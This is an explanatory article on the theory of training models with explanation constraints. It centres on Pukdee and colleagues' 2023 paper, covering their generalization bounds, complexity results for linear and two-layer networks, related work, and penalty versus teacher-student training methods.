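# Learning with Explanation Constraints: Ravikumar and Colleagues on Training Models from Prior Explanations

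## Writing prior knowledge as a constraint on a model's explanations

Learning from explanation constraints trains a machine-learning model on both labelled examples, which have known answers, and statements about how the model should arrive at its answers. People state these explanations first, and the training procedure searches for a model that fits them. Usually, explanations come after training, when an engineer applies a tool that lists the words or pixels behind an opaque model's output. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023), by Rattana Pukdee, Dylan Sam, J. Zico Kolter, Maria-Florina Balcan and Pradeep Ravikumar of Carnegie Mellon University, presents a mathematical theory of when such prior knowledge helps. It measures the benefit mainly by how many fewer labelled examples are needed.

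The group released a first version in March 2023 and took it that year to an ICLR workshop on trustworthy machine learning. Pukdee, Sam, Balcan and Ravikumar, but not Kolter, are listed on a version for an ICML workshop on knowledge and logical reasoning. All five are listed on the final paper, which the group presented as a poster at NeurIPS 2023.

The setting is supervised learning. A learner receives n labelled examples, each with an input x (say, a patient's record with one number per feature) and a label y (whether the patient came back to hospital). It then chooses a model h from a hypothesis class H, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a given shape, to predict y from x. Usually many models in H fit the labels about equally well but rely on different features, and the labels alone are not enough to determine which one to trust.

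In a well-known case, researchers trained a model on hospital data about pneumonia patients, and it learned that asthma lowers the risk of readmission. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care, which improved their outcomes. More data from the same hospitals would have reinforced the error. A doctor could have prevented it by stating beforehand that asthma must not lower the predicted risk.

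Expressing that sentence mathematically requires a measure of how a feature affects a model's output. The usual choice is the input gradient, a vector of slopes that measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. In a linear model, the slopes are the weights and are the same for every patient, while in a neural network they vary with the input. The doctor's sentence becomes the condition that the slope for asthma must not be negative.

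### Earlier methods, and the theory they lacked

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the pneumonia case to motivate a training method. An expert supplies a mask, a table of zeros and ones that marks which features should be irrelevant in which examples. The training loss is the usual prediction loss plus a multiple of the squared input gradients at the marked places, which penalizes the network for relying on marked features. One of their tests used Decoy MNIST, an altered set of handwritten digits. Each image has a small grey square in one corner, whose shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the mask marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on clean digits.

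In an appendix to the same work, Ross and colleagues made tiny synthetic images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. With everything except the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 100 examples, while an unmasked network needed almost 10,000. But masking only the corners lowered accuracy when the training set was small, and accuracy recovered only once the set was large enough. They suspected that the top-row rule is inherently harder to learn. Telling a network what to ignore can therefore increase or reduce the number of labels it needs, and the method provides no way to predict which will happen.

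Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the input gradient with a contextual decomposition score, which splits a network's output into the part due to a chosen group of features and the remainder. They used a public collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear in about half the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these images learns to look for patches. When Rieger and colleagues penalised the network for giving the patches any importance, its F1 score (a measure between 0 and 1 that balances missed cancers against false alarms) rose from 0.56 to 0.61 on test images without patches. The cruder remedy of deleting the patched images from the training set gave 0.59. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues scored only 0.46, although memory limits had restricted it to small batches and prevented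 a wide search for good settings.

Both groups reported encouraging results, but neither had a theorem about when a penalty should help or by how much. At the same NeurIPS, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) raised doubts about the practice itself. They argued in *Use perturbations when learning from explanations* that existing methods must smooth a model strongly before its explanations match the human ones, and that this smoothing hurts performance.

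The proof technique comes from *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, in which Balcan and Blum (2010) asked how unlabelled examples can help a learner. Their theory starts from a belief about how the right model relates to the data, for instance that its boundary does not cut through a cluster of points. Every model gets a score between 0 and 1 at each input for its compatibility with the belief, and the average score can be estimated from unlabelled examples alone. Models with low average scores are ruled out before any labels are used. How much this reduces the need for labels depends on whether the right model fits the belief and on how many wrong models the belief rules out. If the points fill a ball evenly, there are no clusters to cut, so the belief rules out nothing. Pukdee and colleagues replaced compatibility with agreement with an explanation, and otherwise largely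 followed Balcan and Blum's argument.

### From a sentence to a set

Suppose an expert knows that feature 1 must matter more than feature 2. Pukdee and colleagues introduce their definitions with this example, which can illustrate all of them.

An explanation is any function g(h, x) that maps a model h and an input x to a vector. In the example, g(h, x) is the input gradient, and h has to be the model's numerical score because the gradient of a yes-or-no output is zero almost everywhere. The expert's knowledge is expressed as a set C(x) of allowed explanations, which may differ from input to input. In the example, C(x) is the set of all vectors u with u₁ > u₂. The explanation constraint at x requires g(h, x) to be in C(x).

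The model h(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ has the gradient (3, 2) at every input, so it always meets the constraint. The model h(x) = x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁), so it meets the constraint only where x₂ > x₁. Because the constraint uses signed slopes, a gradient of (1, −5) also satisfies it, even though feature 2 then has five times as large an effect on the output as feature 1. An expert who means the size of the effect should use |u₁| > |u₂| instead. Mistakes like this are easy to make, and no later step in the theory would reveal them.

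Training needs a quantity to minimize, which here is the explanation loss φ(h, x). It is never negative, and it is zero whenever g(h, x) lies in C(x). The simplest version equals 1 when g(h, x) lies outside C(x) and 0 otherwise. A graded version for the running example is max(0, u₂ − u₁), which shrinks as the two slopes approach the right order. However, the formal definition does not require φ to be positive when a model breaks the constraint.

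The last definitions concern new data. The expected explanation loss of h on an input drawn at random from the data distribution D is written φ(h, D), and h is a CE model if φ(h, D) ≤ τ for a chosen tolerance τ. The first version of the paper uses the term "EPAC model", from "Explanation constraints Probably Approximately Correct". If the two features are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, x₁x₂ breaks the constraint half the time. Its expected 0–1 loss is 0.5, so it is a CE model at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.1. Raising τ expands the class of CE models until it includes all of H. The tolerance can be zero, but Pukdee and colleagues consider that too strict in general when the explanations are noisy.

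### Who supplies the constraint, and at what price

The definitions don't specify where C(x) comes from. The most direct source, and the most expensive, is an expert who annotates examples one at a time. Ross and colleagues remark that "annotation is never free". They had to mask about 1,000 of their synthetic images, 5% of the data, before the network switched rules, though 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated examples. Pukdee and colleagues distinguish n labelled examples, k examples with annotated explanations, and a stock of unlabelled examples. They consider labels the most expensive in many cases, unlabelled examples cheap, and explanations somewhere in between. But if the expert can write φ as a formula, a computer can evaluate it on any unlabelled input without further annotation.

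Software can do some of the annotating. In the skin-cancer study, Rieger and colleagues marked patches by using a standard segmentation algorithm to cut each photograph into regions and a filter to pick out those whose colour was far from typical Caucasian skin. This took little labour, but it ties the constraint to one group of patients. In *Losses over Labels*, Sam and Kolter (2022) took constraints from other trained models, which detect attributes such as colour or the presence of water in pictures of animals. A computer can calculate a detector's input gradient directly, but the gradient may be noisy, so they trained the new model to match only its largest entries. This method requires a detector that has already been trained, and anything the detector learned wrongly can carry over into the constraint.

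Weak labelers take even less of an expert's time. A weak labeler is a simple rule for guessing labels, such as counting a restaurant review as positive if it contains the word "delicious". An approximate gradient of the rule indicates which words should affect the model's prediction, and in which direction. The expert writes the rule once and can run it over any amount of text. Pukdee and colleagues got the constraints for their tests on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews this way, using a single rule for each. A rule about one word is right only some of the time, and it doesn't help with reviews that praise the food in other words.

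A language model might replace the expert altogether. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the names of a feature and the outcome to predict, without showing it any data, and asked it to score the feature's importance from 0 to 1. They then trained ordinary prediction models on the highest-scoring features. On fourteen small datasets, the results were competitive with those of the LASSO, a standard statistical method that uses the data to choose features. The approach also worked well on hospital records with about 3,000 features. Small models were unreliable. On a basketball dataset, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 chose features little better than at random.

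Jeong and colleagues used the scores to discard features, but turning them into training constraints would be a small step. A ranking that puts blood pressure above weight is a concrete case of the running example. But they found that the scores did not consistently follow any one statistical measure of importance, so a high score does not guarantee a steep input gradient. A score for a feature also yields the same C(x) for every patient, although many features matter only in combination with others. Jeong and colleagues also warn that names can be missing or uninformative, that models inherit biases from their training text, and that the meaning of a name can conflict with the statistics of a dataset collected in a skewed way. This conflict is a drawback when choosing features, but it can be the very reason to use a constraint. The pneumonia data were skewed in this way, and the doctor's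 knowledge was valuable because it disagreed with them.

### From k annotated examples to new inputs

Whatever the source, people often check the constraint on only k inputs, while the definition of a CE model concerns all the inputs that might turn up. Proposition 3.1 of the paper connects the two. If the average explanation loss of h on k randomly drawn examples is at most τ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

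φ(h, D) ≤ τ + 2Rₖ(G) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k).

G is the collection of explanation losses φ(h, ·), one for each model h in H, and Rₖ(G) is its Rademacher complexity. For any class F of functions and n random inputs, this quantity is

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is plus or minus 1 by the toss of a coin and the expectation runs over both tosses and inputs. In words: attach random signs to the data, let the class offer the function that matches them best, and record how good the match is on average. A class with a single function scores zero. A class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce every pattern of signs scores 1, and fitting the data with such a class proves nothing, because it would have fitted noise just as well.

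The proposition needs this term because the learner searches for a model that passes the checks. The model x₁x₂ breaks the constraint at half of all inputs, so it would pass 20 random checks by luck only about once in a million tries. If someone had chosen that model beforehand, 20 checks would be ample. However, a rich hypothesis class may well contain some model that satisfies the constraint on exactly those 20 inputs and nowhere else, and the search can find it. Rₖ(G) accounts for this possibility, while the square-root term accounts for the chance that the random sample is unrepresentative. Both terms usually shrink as k grows.

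All of this assumes that "meeting the constraint at a new input" is well defined. Appendix B of the paper covers the cases. When C(x) has a formula, as in the running example, anyone can check a new input and the proposition applies as it stands. When annotators have given C(x) at k inputs and its values elsewhere are unrelated, the k sets carry no information about the next one. One can still define φ as zero at every input without an annotation, as the definition allows. A model that meets the constraint on the sample will then have a low expected loss, but the guarantee is vacuous, as Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the constraint still shrinks the hypothesis class. This is true of the set of models that meet the constraint at the k annotated inputs, but not of the class of CE models if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, because k single points then have probability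 zero and every model in H has an expected loss of zero.

Pukdee and colleagues are most interested in the case between these extremes, in which a true φ exists but the learner has only its values on the sample. For example, no formula defines the "background" of a handwritten digit, yet the masks over the backgrounds of different images plainly have something in common. If some family of functions, such as two-layer neural networks, approximates the unknown losses well, the complexity of that family can be used in place of Rₖ(G). Simple constraints need only a small family and therefore fewer annotations. But for the constraint in Appendix D, which requires the model to agree with a noisy classifier, Rₖ(G) is exactly half the Rademacher complexity of H itself. Learning such a constraint takes a number of annotations of the same order as the number of labels needed for the task, so replacing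 labels with annotations is worthwhile only if an annotation costs less than a label.

Appendix D also has a simple case in which H contains the linear models h(x) = w·x and the expert supplies the direction w′ in which the gradient should point. The explanation loss is the angle between w and w′ in degrees, divided by 180 because the theorem behind Proposition 3.1 assumes losses between 0 and 1. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so each loss in G is a constant. The constant that best matches k random signs is 1 when most of them are plus and 0 when most are minus. The average match is then half the expected absolute value of the signs' mean, which is at most 1/(2√k).

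Pukdee and colleagues give a complexity bound of π/(2√k), with the angle in radians, but do not calculate what it implies for k. With δ = 0.05, the slack that Proposition 3.1 adds to τ is 1/√k + √(ln 80 / 2k), or about 2.48/√k. For k = 20, the number of annotated examples in the paper's own synthetic tests, the slack is 0.555, or 100 degrees. A direction picked at random is on average 90 degrees from w′, so the guarantee is weaker than what guessing achieves. For k = 2,000, the slack is 0.0555, or 10 degrees.

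Yet one gradient is enough, because the loss of a linear model is the same at every input. Its sample average therefore equals its expected value exactly, and the true slack is zero from the first example onward. Learning with Explanation Constraints notes that one gradient identifies the gradient of a linear model everywhere. The bound is loose because the Rademacher term includes the scatter of the coin tosses even when no loss in the class varies with x, and because the square root allows for an effect from the draw of examples that is absent here. Anyone who used the proposition to plan an annotation budget would request about 200,000 gradients to get within one degree of w′.

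## Estimating how many labels a constraint saves

A learner that chooses from fewer models needs fewer labels to choose well. Theorem 3.2 of *Learning with Explanation Constraints* makes this precise. Write H(τ) for the class of CE models at tolerance τ, h*(τ) for the most accurate model in that class, and err(h) for the probability that h mislabels a new input. Among the models whose average explanation loss on the k annotated inputs is at most τ, the learner takes the one with the fewest errors on the n labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, this model h satisfies

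err(h) ≤ err(h*(τ − εₖ)) + 2Rₙ(H(τ + εₖ)) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n),

where εₖ is the slack that Proposition 3.1 adds to τ. Without a constraint, the standard guarantee is

err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H) + 2√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where h* is the most accurate model in all of H.

The first term in each bound is the error of the best model available. A constraint can raise this term by excluding h*, but it can't lower it. The other two terms have the same roles as in Proposition 3.1. All of the saving in labels comes from the complexity term, which accounts for models that fit the sample by chance and shrinks as the class shrinks. The last term depends on n and δ but not on the class, so no constraint reduces it.

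The theorem has two tolerances because the explanation loss measured on k examples can be too high or too low, with high probability by at most εₖ. When that bound holds, every model that passes the check belongs to H(τ + εₖ), so a model that fits the labels by chance can mislead the learner only if it is in that class. Every model in H(τ − εₖ) passes the check, so the learner's choice fits the labels at least as well as h*(τ − εₖ) does. Applying the usual generalization argument for labeled data to H(τ + εₖ) completes the proof.

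Explanation losses are never negative, so if τ is smaller than εₖ, the class H(τ − εₖ) is empty and the theorem guarantees nothing. With 20 annotated gradients, the slack is 100 degrees, which would rule out any useful tolerance. Pukdee and colleagues have a separate result for zero tolerance, Theorem G.1, but it assumes that some model in H both labels everything correctly and meets the constraint perfectly.

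### Weighing the smaller class against the lost models

Appendix C of the paper combines the gain and the cost in one number. It assumes unlimited explanation data, so that εₖ is zero, and defines the goodness of a constraint as

[Rₙ(H) − Rₙ(H(τ))] + [err(h*) − err(h*(τ))].

The first bracket is the reduction in complexity and is never negative. The second reflects the accuracy lost by excluding models and is never positive. As n grows, both complexities go to zero for any class that can be learned from labels, while the second bracket does not change. Pukdee and colleagues give the limit as zero, which is right only if the constraint keeps a model as good as h*. Otherwise the limit is negative.

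Suppose that Rₙ(H) is 1/√n, that the constraint reduces it to 0.2/√n, and that the best remaining model has an error rate two percentage points higher than that of h*. The goodness is then 0.8/√n − 0.02, which is 0.06 at 100 labels, zero at 1,600 and negative beyond that. The definition also omits the factor of 2 multiplying the complexity in both bounds. With that factor included, the constraint would give a better bound up to 6,400 labels.

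The pneumonia case shows a limit of this way of counting. Both bounds concern new patients from the same distribution as the training data, and in that distribution asthmatic patients really did better. A model that satisfies the doctor's constraint may therefore make more errors by this measure, and with enough labels the constraint would have negative goodness. The constraint is valuable when the model influences who gets care, a case Theorem 3.2 does not cover.

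### Linear models

How far a constraint reduces complexity depends on the class and the data. Pukdee and colleagues work this out for constraints on the input gradient, beginning with linear models h(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has length at most B. The inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and w must lie within an angle τ (now in radians) of a reference direction w′. The usual complexity bound for the unconstrained class is B/√n. Theorem 4.1 multiplies it by

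sin(τ)·p + (1 − p)/2, with p = erf(√d·sin(τ)/√2),

where erf is the error function from statistics. For large d, p is close to the probability that a random direction lies within τ of the perpendicular to w′.

The proof starts from the random signs σᵢ in the definition of Rademacher complexity. A linear model's match with the signs is w·v/n, where v is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its sign. An unconstrained learner points w in the direction of v and achieves B‖v‖/n. A constrained learner must keep w within an angle τ of w′. Let θ be the angle between v and w′. If θ is at most τ, the constraint doesn't reduce the best match. If θ is between τ and 90 degrees plus τ, the best match is multiplied by cos(θ − τ). If θ is larger, every allowed direction is more than 90 degrees from v, so the learner does best with w = 0.

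Theorem 4.1 averages this factor over the sphere. The appendix describes θ as uniform between 0 and 180 degrees, which is true only in two dimensions. In high dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to w′. The proof still holds because it relies only on symmetry about 90 degrees. For two angles within τ of 90 degrees, one a below 90 and the other a above, the factors add up to 2 sin(τ)cos(a), so they average at most sin(τ). This band of angles has probability p and contributes at most sin(τ)·p. Angles above the band contribute nothing. Angles below it have probability (1 − p)/2, and for them the proof replaces the factor with 1, its largest possible value.

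That last step is loose when τ is small. The paper gives no numerical examples of the formula, so the table shows its values for d = 100, along with an approximate direct calculation of the average that skips this step.

| Tolerance τ | In degrees | Factor from Theorem 4.1 | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 8.6 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
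| 0.5 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When τ is below about 0.15, the theorem's factor rises as the constraint tightens, even though the class is shrinking. This is partly fixable, because each class contains all the classes with smaller tolerances, so the factor of 0.20 at τ = 0.15 also holds for every smaller τ. But the directly calculated factor keeps falling until τ = 0, where only the length of w is left to learn. The theorem's formula does better in higher dimensions, where at d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1 it gives 0.10, which is sin(τ).

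Because complexity falls with the square root of n, a factor c in the complexity is worth a factor c² in labels. A factor of 0.20 would mean 4% of the labels. The saving in the full guarantee is smaller, since the last term of the bound does not move. Take B = 10, δ = 0.05 and unlimited explanation data. Without the constraint, 10,000 labels guarantee an error within 0.23 of the best model's. With it, the same guarantee takes about 870 labels instead of 400. (Theorem 3.2 concerns yes-or-no outputs and Theorem 4.1 numerical scores. The sum joins them by using a loss that falls in a straight line from 1, at a score of 1 on the wrong side, to 0 at a score of 1 on the right side.)

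Pukdee and colleagues also conclude that a tolerance of order 1/√n gives a fast rate, meaning a complexity that shrinks like 1/n. This follows from their formula only when d is much larger than n, because otherwise the term (1 − p)/2 dominates. With 1,000 labels, that term drops to the size of τ at about 3,450 dimensions; with a million labels, it does so at about 9.5 million dimensions. A sharper proof would still require d to be at least of order n, because even at τ = 0 the direct calculation gives a complexity of about 0.4B/√(nd).

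Theorem H.1 gives the same three cases for any set of inputs, and it shows for which data the constraint helps most. If the inputs lie along w′, then v points either towards w′ or directly away from it, so the factor is 1 or 0 and the constraint halves the complexity. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular to w′, so is v, and the factor is close to sin(τ). For example, suppose an expert says that only feature 1 matters, while the data vary mostly in feature 2. An unconstrained learner can use feature 2 to fit almost anything, and the constraint removes that freedom. If feature 2 hardly varies, the learner has little such freedom to begin with.

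But a large drop in complexity doesn't by itself make a constraint useful. On inputs exactly perpendicular to w′, the reference model outputs zero, and the constrained models' scores are at most sin(τ) times the usual size. Scores this small prevent the models from fitting noise, but also from fitting much signal. Whether the constraint helps overall depends on the second bracket of the goodness measure, which Theorem H.1 doesn't cover.

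### Two-layer networks

A two-layer network with m hidden units computes h(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ·max(0, uⱼ·x), where uⱼ is a vector of length 1 that sets the direction unit j responds to, and wⱼ is the unit's weight in the output. If the absolute weights add up to at most B and the mean squared length of an input is at most C², the standard complexity bound is 2BC/√n. Theorem 4.2 requires the gradient of h to stay within τ of the gradient of a reference network h′ at almost every input, which limits the complexity to at most 3τmC/√n.

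The new bound is lower when τ is below 2B/3m. With B = 10 and m = 100, the threshold is 0.067, and at τ = 0.02 the constraint multiplies the bound by 0.3. The complexity term then reaches the same value with 91% fewer labels. The appendix has a slightly tighter version with 2m + q in place of 3m, where q is the number of units in h′ with weights smaller than τ. If q = 0, the factor in this example is 0.2.

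The proof is easiest to follow with one unit in each network. The gradient of h is wu where u·x is positive and zero elsewhere, and the gradient of h′ has the same form with w′ and u′. If u and u′ differ, then on some inputs only h's unit is active. The gradients there differ by wu, so |w| can be at most τ. On other inputs only the unit of h′ is active, so |w′| can be at most τ as well. If u and u′ are equal, the constraint requires only that w and w′ differ by at most τ. So when |w′| is larger than τ, u must equal u′, and labels are needed only to determine w within an interval of width 2τ. With many units, the same argument applies to each one, which is why m appears in the bound.

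Requiring the gradients to match exactly is a severe constraint. Tilting a unit of weight 1 by a thousandth of a degree barely changes the network's outputs. But in a thin wedge of inputs, either the original unit or the tilted one is on while the other is off, so the gradients differ by 1 and the constraint excludes the tilted network. Anyone who can state such a constraint already knows the direction of every important hidden unit in the answer. Pukdee and colleagues leave a milder loss, the distance between the gradients, to future work.

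The theorem also needs data in every region where a different set of units is active. For two networks of 100 units, there can be 2²⁰⁰ regions, or about 10⁶⁰. "Learning with Explanation Constraints" calls this a weak assumption in its main text because a Gaussian distribution has positive density everywhere. But some of the regions may not exist unless the input dimension d is much larger than the number of units m, so the appendix assumes that it is. A finite number of annotations also cannot establish that a network belongs to the class. Proposition 3.1 relies on losses between 0 and 1, but the explanation loss in Theorem 4.2 is infinite wherever the gradients are more than τ apart.

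Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show how much depends on these assumptions in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if learning it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the models that remain possible. The gradient at a single point is informative for linear models, but not for the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. In that larger class, the function that best matches the random signs can be bent in a tiny neighbourhood of the point until its gradient there matches the explanation. This leaves its values at the sample points unchanged, so the complexity stays the same. The same bending would work at any finite number of points. Allowing linear functions to have tiny, steep wiggles is enough to make the gradient uninformative, but it becomes informative again in classes with small gradients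 and low curvature.

### Other estimates of the saving

Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 reduce the complexity by a factor, but an explanation that nearly determines the label can reduce it far more. In *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) studied the classification of graphs, such as molecules, where the explanation is the part of the graph that decides the label. They measured complexity with a variant of the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. The variant counts only graphs with different explanations. In one example, every graph contains a large ring plus either a triangle (label 0) or a square (label 1), and the class consists of all possible classifiers. The ordinary VC dimension is infinite, so no number of labels is sufficient in general. The variant is 2 because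 there are only two explanations.

Their learning rule trains a classifier in the usual way, but if a new graph contains the explanation of a training graph, the rule gives it the training graph's label. For a tolerated excess error ε, the number of labels needed grows as d·log²(d)/ε², where d is now the modified VC dimension. The theorem requires that changes outside the explanation almost never alter the label.

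Zheng and colleagues also showed that using an explanation to make extra training examples, by altering the rest of the graph, can make a task harder to learn. In their counterexample, graphs with label 0 have n edges and contain a ring, graphs with label 1 have n + 1 edges and contain a star, and the classifier can only count edges. Two labelled graphs are enough to learn the task. But adding one edge to a ring graph produces a graph with n + 1 edges and label 0, so the edge count no longer separates the classes. The altered graphs therefore have to resemble real ones. In a test on synthetic graphs where they did, a network trained on four examples plus the altered graphs exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with about 75% without the altered graphs.

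*CoT Information* (2025) gives a similar result for models that learn from written-out reasoning steps as well as answers. The better the steps reveal which models would give wrong answers, the fewer examples are needed.

All these results still need labels. In *Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints*, Agrawal, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2025) looked for guarantees that need none. An expert supplies several weak labelers, each covering some of the inputs, and an upper limit ηⱼ on how often labeler j is wrong on the inputs it covers. The model may disagree with labeler j on at most that share of those inputs. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a smaller class of models reduces the number of labels needed, but without any labels to choose a model from the class, its size implies nothing about the chosen model's accuracy.

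They therefore bound the error directly. If the true classifier meets the constraints and belongs to the class, the constrained models are correct wherever they all agree. A constrained model and the true classifier each differ from labeler j on at most a share ηⱼ of the inputs it covers, so they differ from each other on at most 2ηⱼ of those inputs. Theorem 4.5 gives a tighter bound when labelers conflict. Suppose two labelers with opposite labels each cover 30% of the inputs, 10% fall under both, and each labeler is wrong on a fifth of its inputs. Adding the separate bounds limits the error to 48% of the covered inputs, while the theorem limits it to 28%. Any model must disagree with one of the labelers wherever they conflict. This uses up most of its allowed disagreement, so it must agree with them on most of the other inputs they cover.

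Theorem 4.6 extends the guarantee to inputs that no labeler covers, if the probability of each label changes gradually from one input to its neighbours. However, the constraints in this work concern a model's outputs, so the theorems provide no error bound for a gradient constraint. The method also needs the limits ηⱼ, which in the experiments usually came from labelled data.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) has one of the few direct measurements of the saving in practice. Tao and Shokri marked the decisive part of each image in three small tasks, one of which was telling apart two bird species that differ only in beak size. Their training method alternates between fitting the labels and drawing the network's internal features towards those of the marked part. It matched the accuracy of training on labels alone with at most a third as many examples, and sometimes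 a tenth. They priced a label at 1.2 cents and a marked box at 3.6 cents. An example with both costs as much as four plain labels, so explaining every image saves money only when it cuts the number of examples more than fourfold. They also tested the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues on the same tasks, and it rarely did better than labels alone.

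## Training a model under the constraint and checking the result

Theorem 3.2 assumes that the learner can find the model with the fewest label errors among those that pass the explanation check. This is hard for neural networks because gradient descent, the usual way to train them, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a single number and has no built-in way to keep a second number within a limit.

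### Adding the constraint to the loss

The simplest remedy is the penalty method, which Ross and colleagues and Rieger and colleagues used. It adds the two losses and minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/k) Σⱼ φ(h, xⱼ),

where ℓ is the label loss and λ is a fixed weight. The tolerance τ no longer appears. The engineer chooses λ, trains the model, and only then learns how well it meets the constraint. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks this sum does not in general have the same solution as the constrained problem.

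Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x from exceeding a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. The penalized version minimizes cos x + λ sin x, and no value of λ gives 30 degrees. For λ below 1 the minimum is at 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and for λ above 1 it is at 0 degrees, where cos x is largest.

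Pukdee and colleagues call their penalty objective an augmented Lagrangian, but methods of that name normally change the weight on the constraint during training. In the basic version that Ramirez and colleagues describe, the weight rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when the model more than satisfies it. Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weights on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried came within a percentage point of the target, although a finer search might have found one that did. The adaptive method hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Pukdee and colleagues did not include an adaptive method in their comparisons.

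The objection is weaker at τ = 0, which Ravikumar and colleagues use in most of their experiments. The explanation loss then measures only violation, and a large enough λ can push it towards zero. Ramirez and colleagues do not criticize penalties on violations, and they accept fixed weights for preferences. A doctor's rule about asthma is a requirement, while the gradient of a rule about the word "delicious" is closer to a preference.

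### The cost of differentiating twice

Gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight in the network. If the explanation loss contains an input gradient, which is itself a derivative, training has to compute the derivative of a derivative. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes this computation, known as double backpropagation. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments, the gradient of the explanation loss took 2.5 times as long to compute as the gradient of the label loss. The penalty method needs both at every step, so a step takes about 3.5 times as long as in ordinary training. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that such difficulties have kept explanation constraints from becoming more popular. Adapting the penalty's weight during training would not make steps faster, because it requires the same gradients. Heo and colleagues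 use a different method, which perturbs the inputs.

In networks built from max(0, ·) units, double backpropagation also leaves out how tilting a unit would switch it on for some inputs and off for others. The derivation in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* shows that the calculation treats each unit as fixed on or off at a given input. Gradient descent on the explanation loss therefore cannot account for the switches that made the constraint in Theorem 4.2 so strict.

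### Alternating between a teacher and a student

The variational method separates the two losses. Its objective is to choose h in H to minimize

(1 − λ)·E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + λ·inf over f in H(τ) of E[ℓ(h(x), f(x))],

where λ is now between 0 and 1. The first term is the expected label loss. The second is the distance from h to the nearest CE model f, measured by how much their predictions differ. The explanation loss no longer applies to h directly, only to f.

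Pukdee and colleagues state without proof that an optimal solution of the constrained problem is also optimal for this objective. Whether this is true depends on ℓ and λ. It is true for the 0–1 loss when λ is at least 1/2. Let h be any model, f its nearest CE model, and D the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Wherever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so err(f) ≤ err(h) + D. Since λ is at least 1/2, the objective at h is at least (1 − λ)(err(h) + D), which is at least (1 − λ)err(f). The objective at the best CE model is no higher than that, so no model has a lower objective.

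It can fail for smaller λ. Suppose h* makes no errors and the best CE model is wrong on 10% of inputs. At λ = 0.3, the objective is 0.07 for the CE model but only 0.03 for h*, which violates the constraint.

With squared error, the claim can fail for every λ below 1. If the target is 0 and the only allowed prediction is 1, the objective for a prediction h is (1 − λ)h² + λ(h − 1)², which is minimized at h = λ rather than at the constrained solution, h = 1. The argument for the 0–1 loss relies on the triangle inequality, which absolute error satisfies but squared error does not, so a regression trained on absolute error would keep the guarantee.

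Searching H(τ) directly for the nearest CE model is not possible in practice, so the algorithm approximates it. Training starts from a model h₀ fitted to the labels alone and repeats two steps for T rounds.

1. Train a teacher f to minimize (1/M) Σ ℓ(f(x), hₜ(x)) + λ·max(0, (1/k) Σ φ(f, x) − τ). The first sum runs over the M unlabelled examples and keeps the teacher close to the current student hₜ. The second runs over the k annotated examples and penalizes the teacher only when its average explanation loss exceeds τ.
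2. Train the next student h to minimize (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(x), y) + (1/M) Σ ℓ(h(x), f(x)). The first sum runs over the n labelled examples. The second runs over the unlabelled examples, where the teacher's predictions stand in for labels.

Without a constraint, the teacher would be the current student, and the procedure would be self-training, an established way to use unlabelled data. The constraint reaches the student through the unlabelled examples, because the student's training doesn't include explanations.

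Only the teacher's training involves double backpropagation. The teacher can have its own learning rate and number of steps, and it can be a smaller network than the student. Whether this saves time overall depends on these choices. If a full-size teacher trains for as many steps as the penalty method would, a single round already takes longer than the penalty method. Pukdee and colleagues report no total training times.

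The λ in the algorithm also differs from the λ in the objective. In the algorithm, λ controls how strongly the teacher must meet the constraint, while the student always weights the labels and the teacher's predictions equally. In the squared-error example, a teacher that predicts 1 therefore produces a student that predicts 1/2, no matter how many rounds follow.

The procedure never projects the final student onto the class of CE models, so the student may violate the explanation constraint. This need not matter for linear models, because a linear student that reproduces a linear teacher's predictions on 1,000 varied inputs with 100 features must have the same weights, and therefore the same gradient. But a neural network can match the teacher's predictions and still have different slopes between those inputs, so its explanation loss needs to be checked separately on fresh inputs.

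### Tests with known gradients

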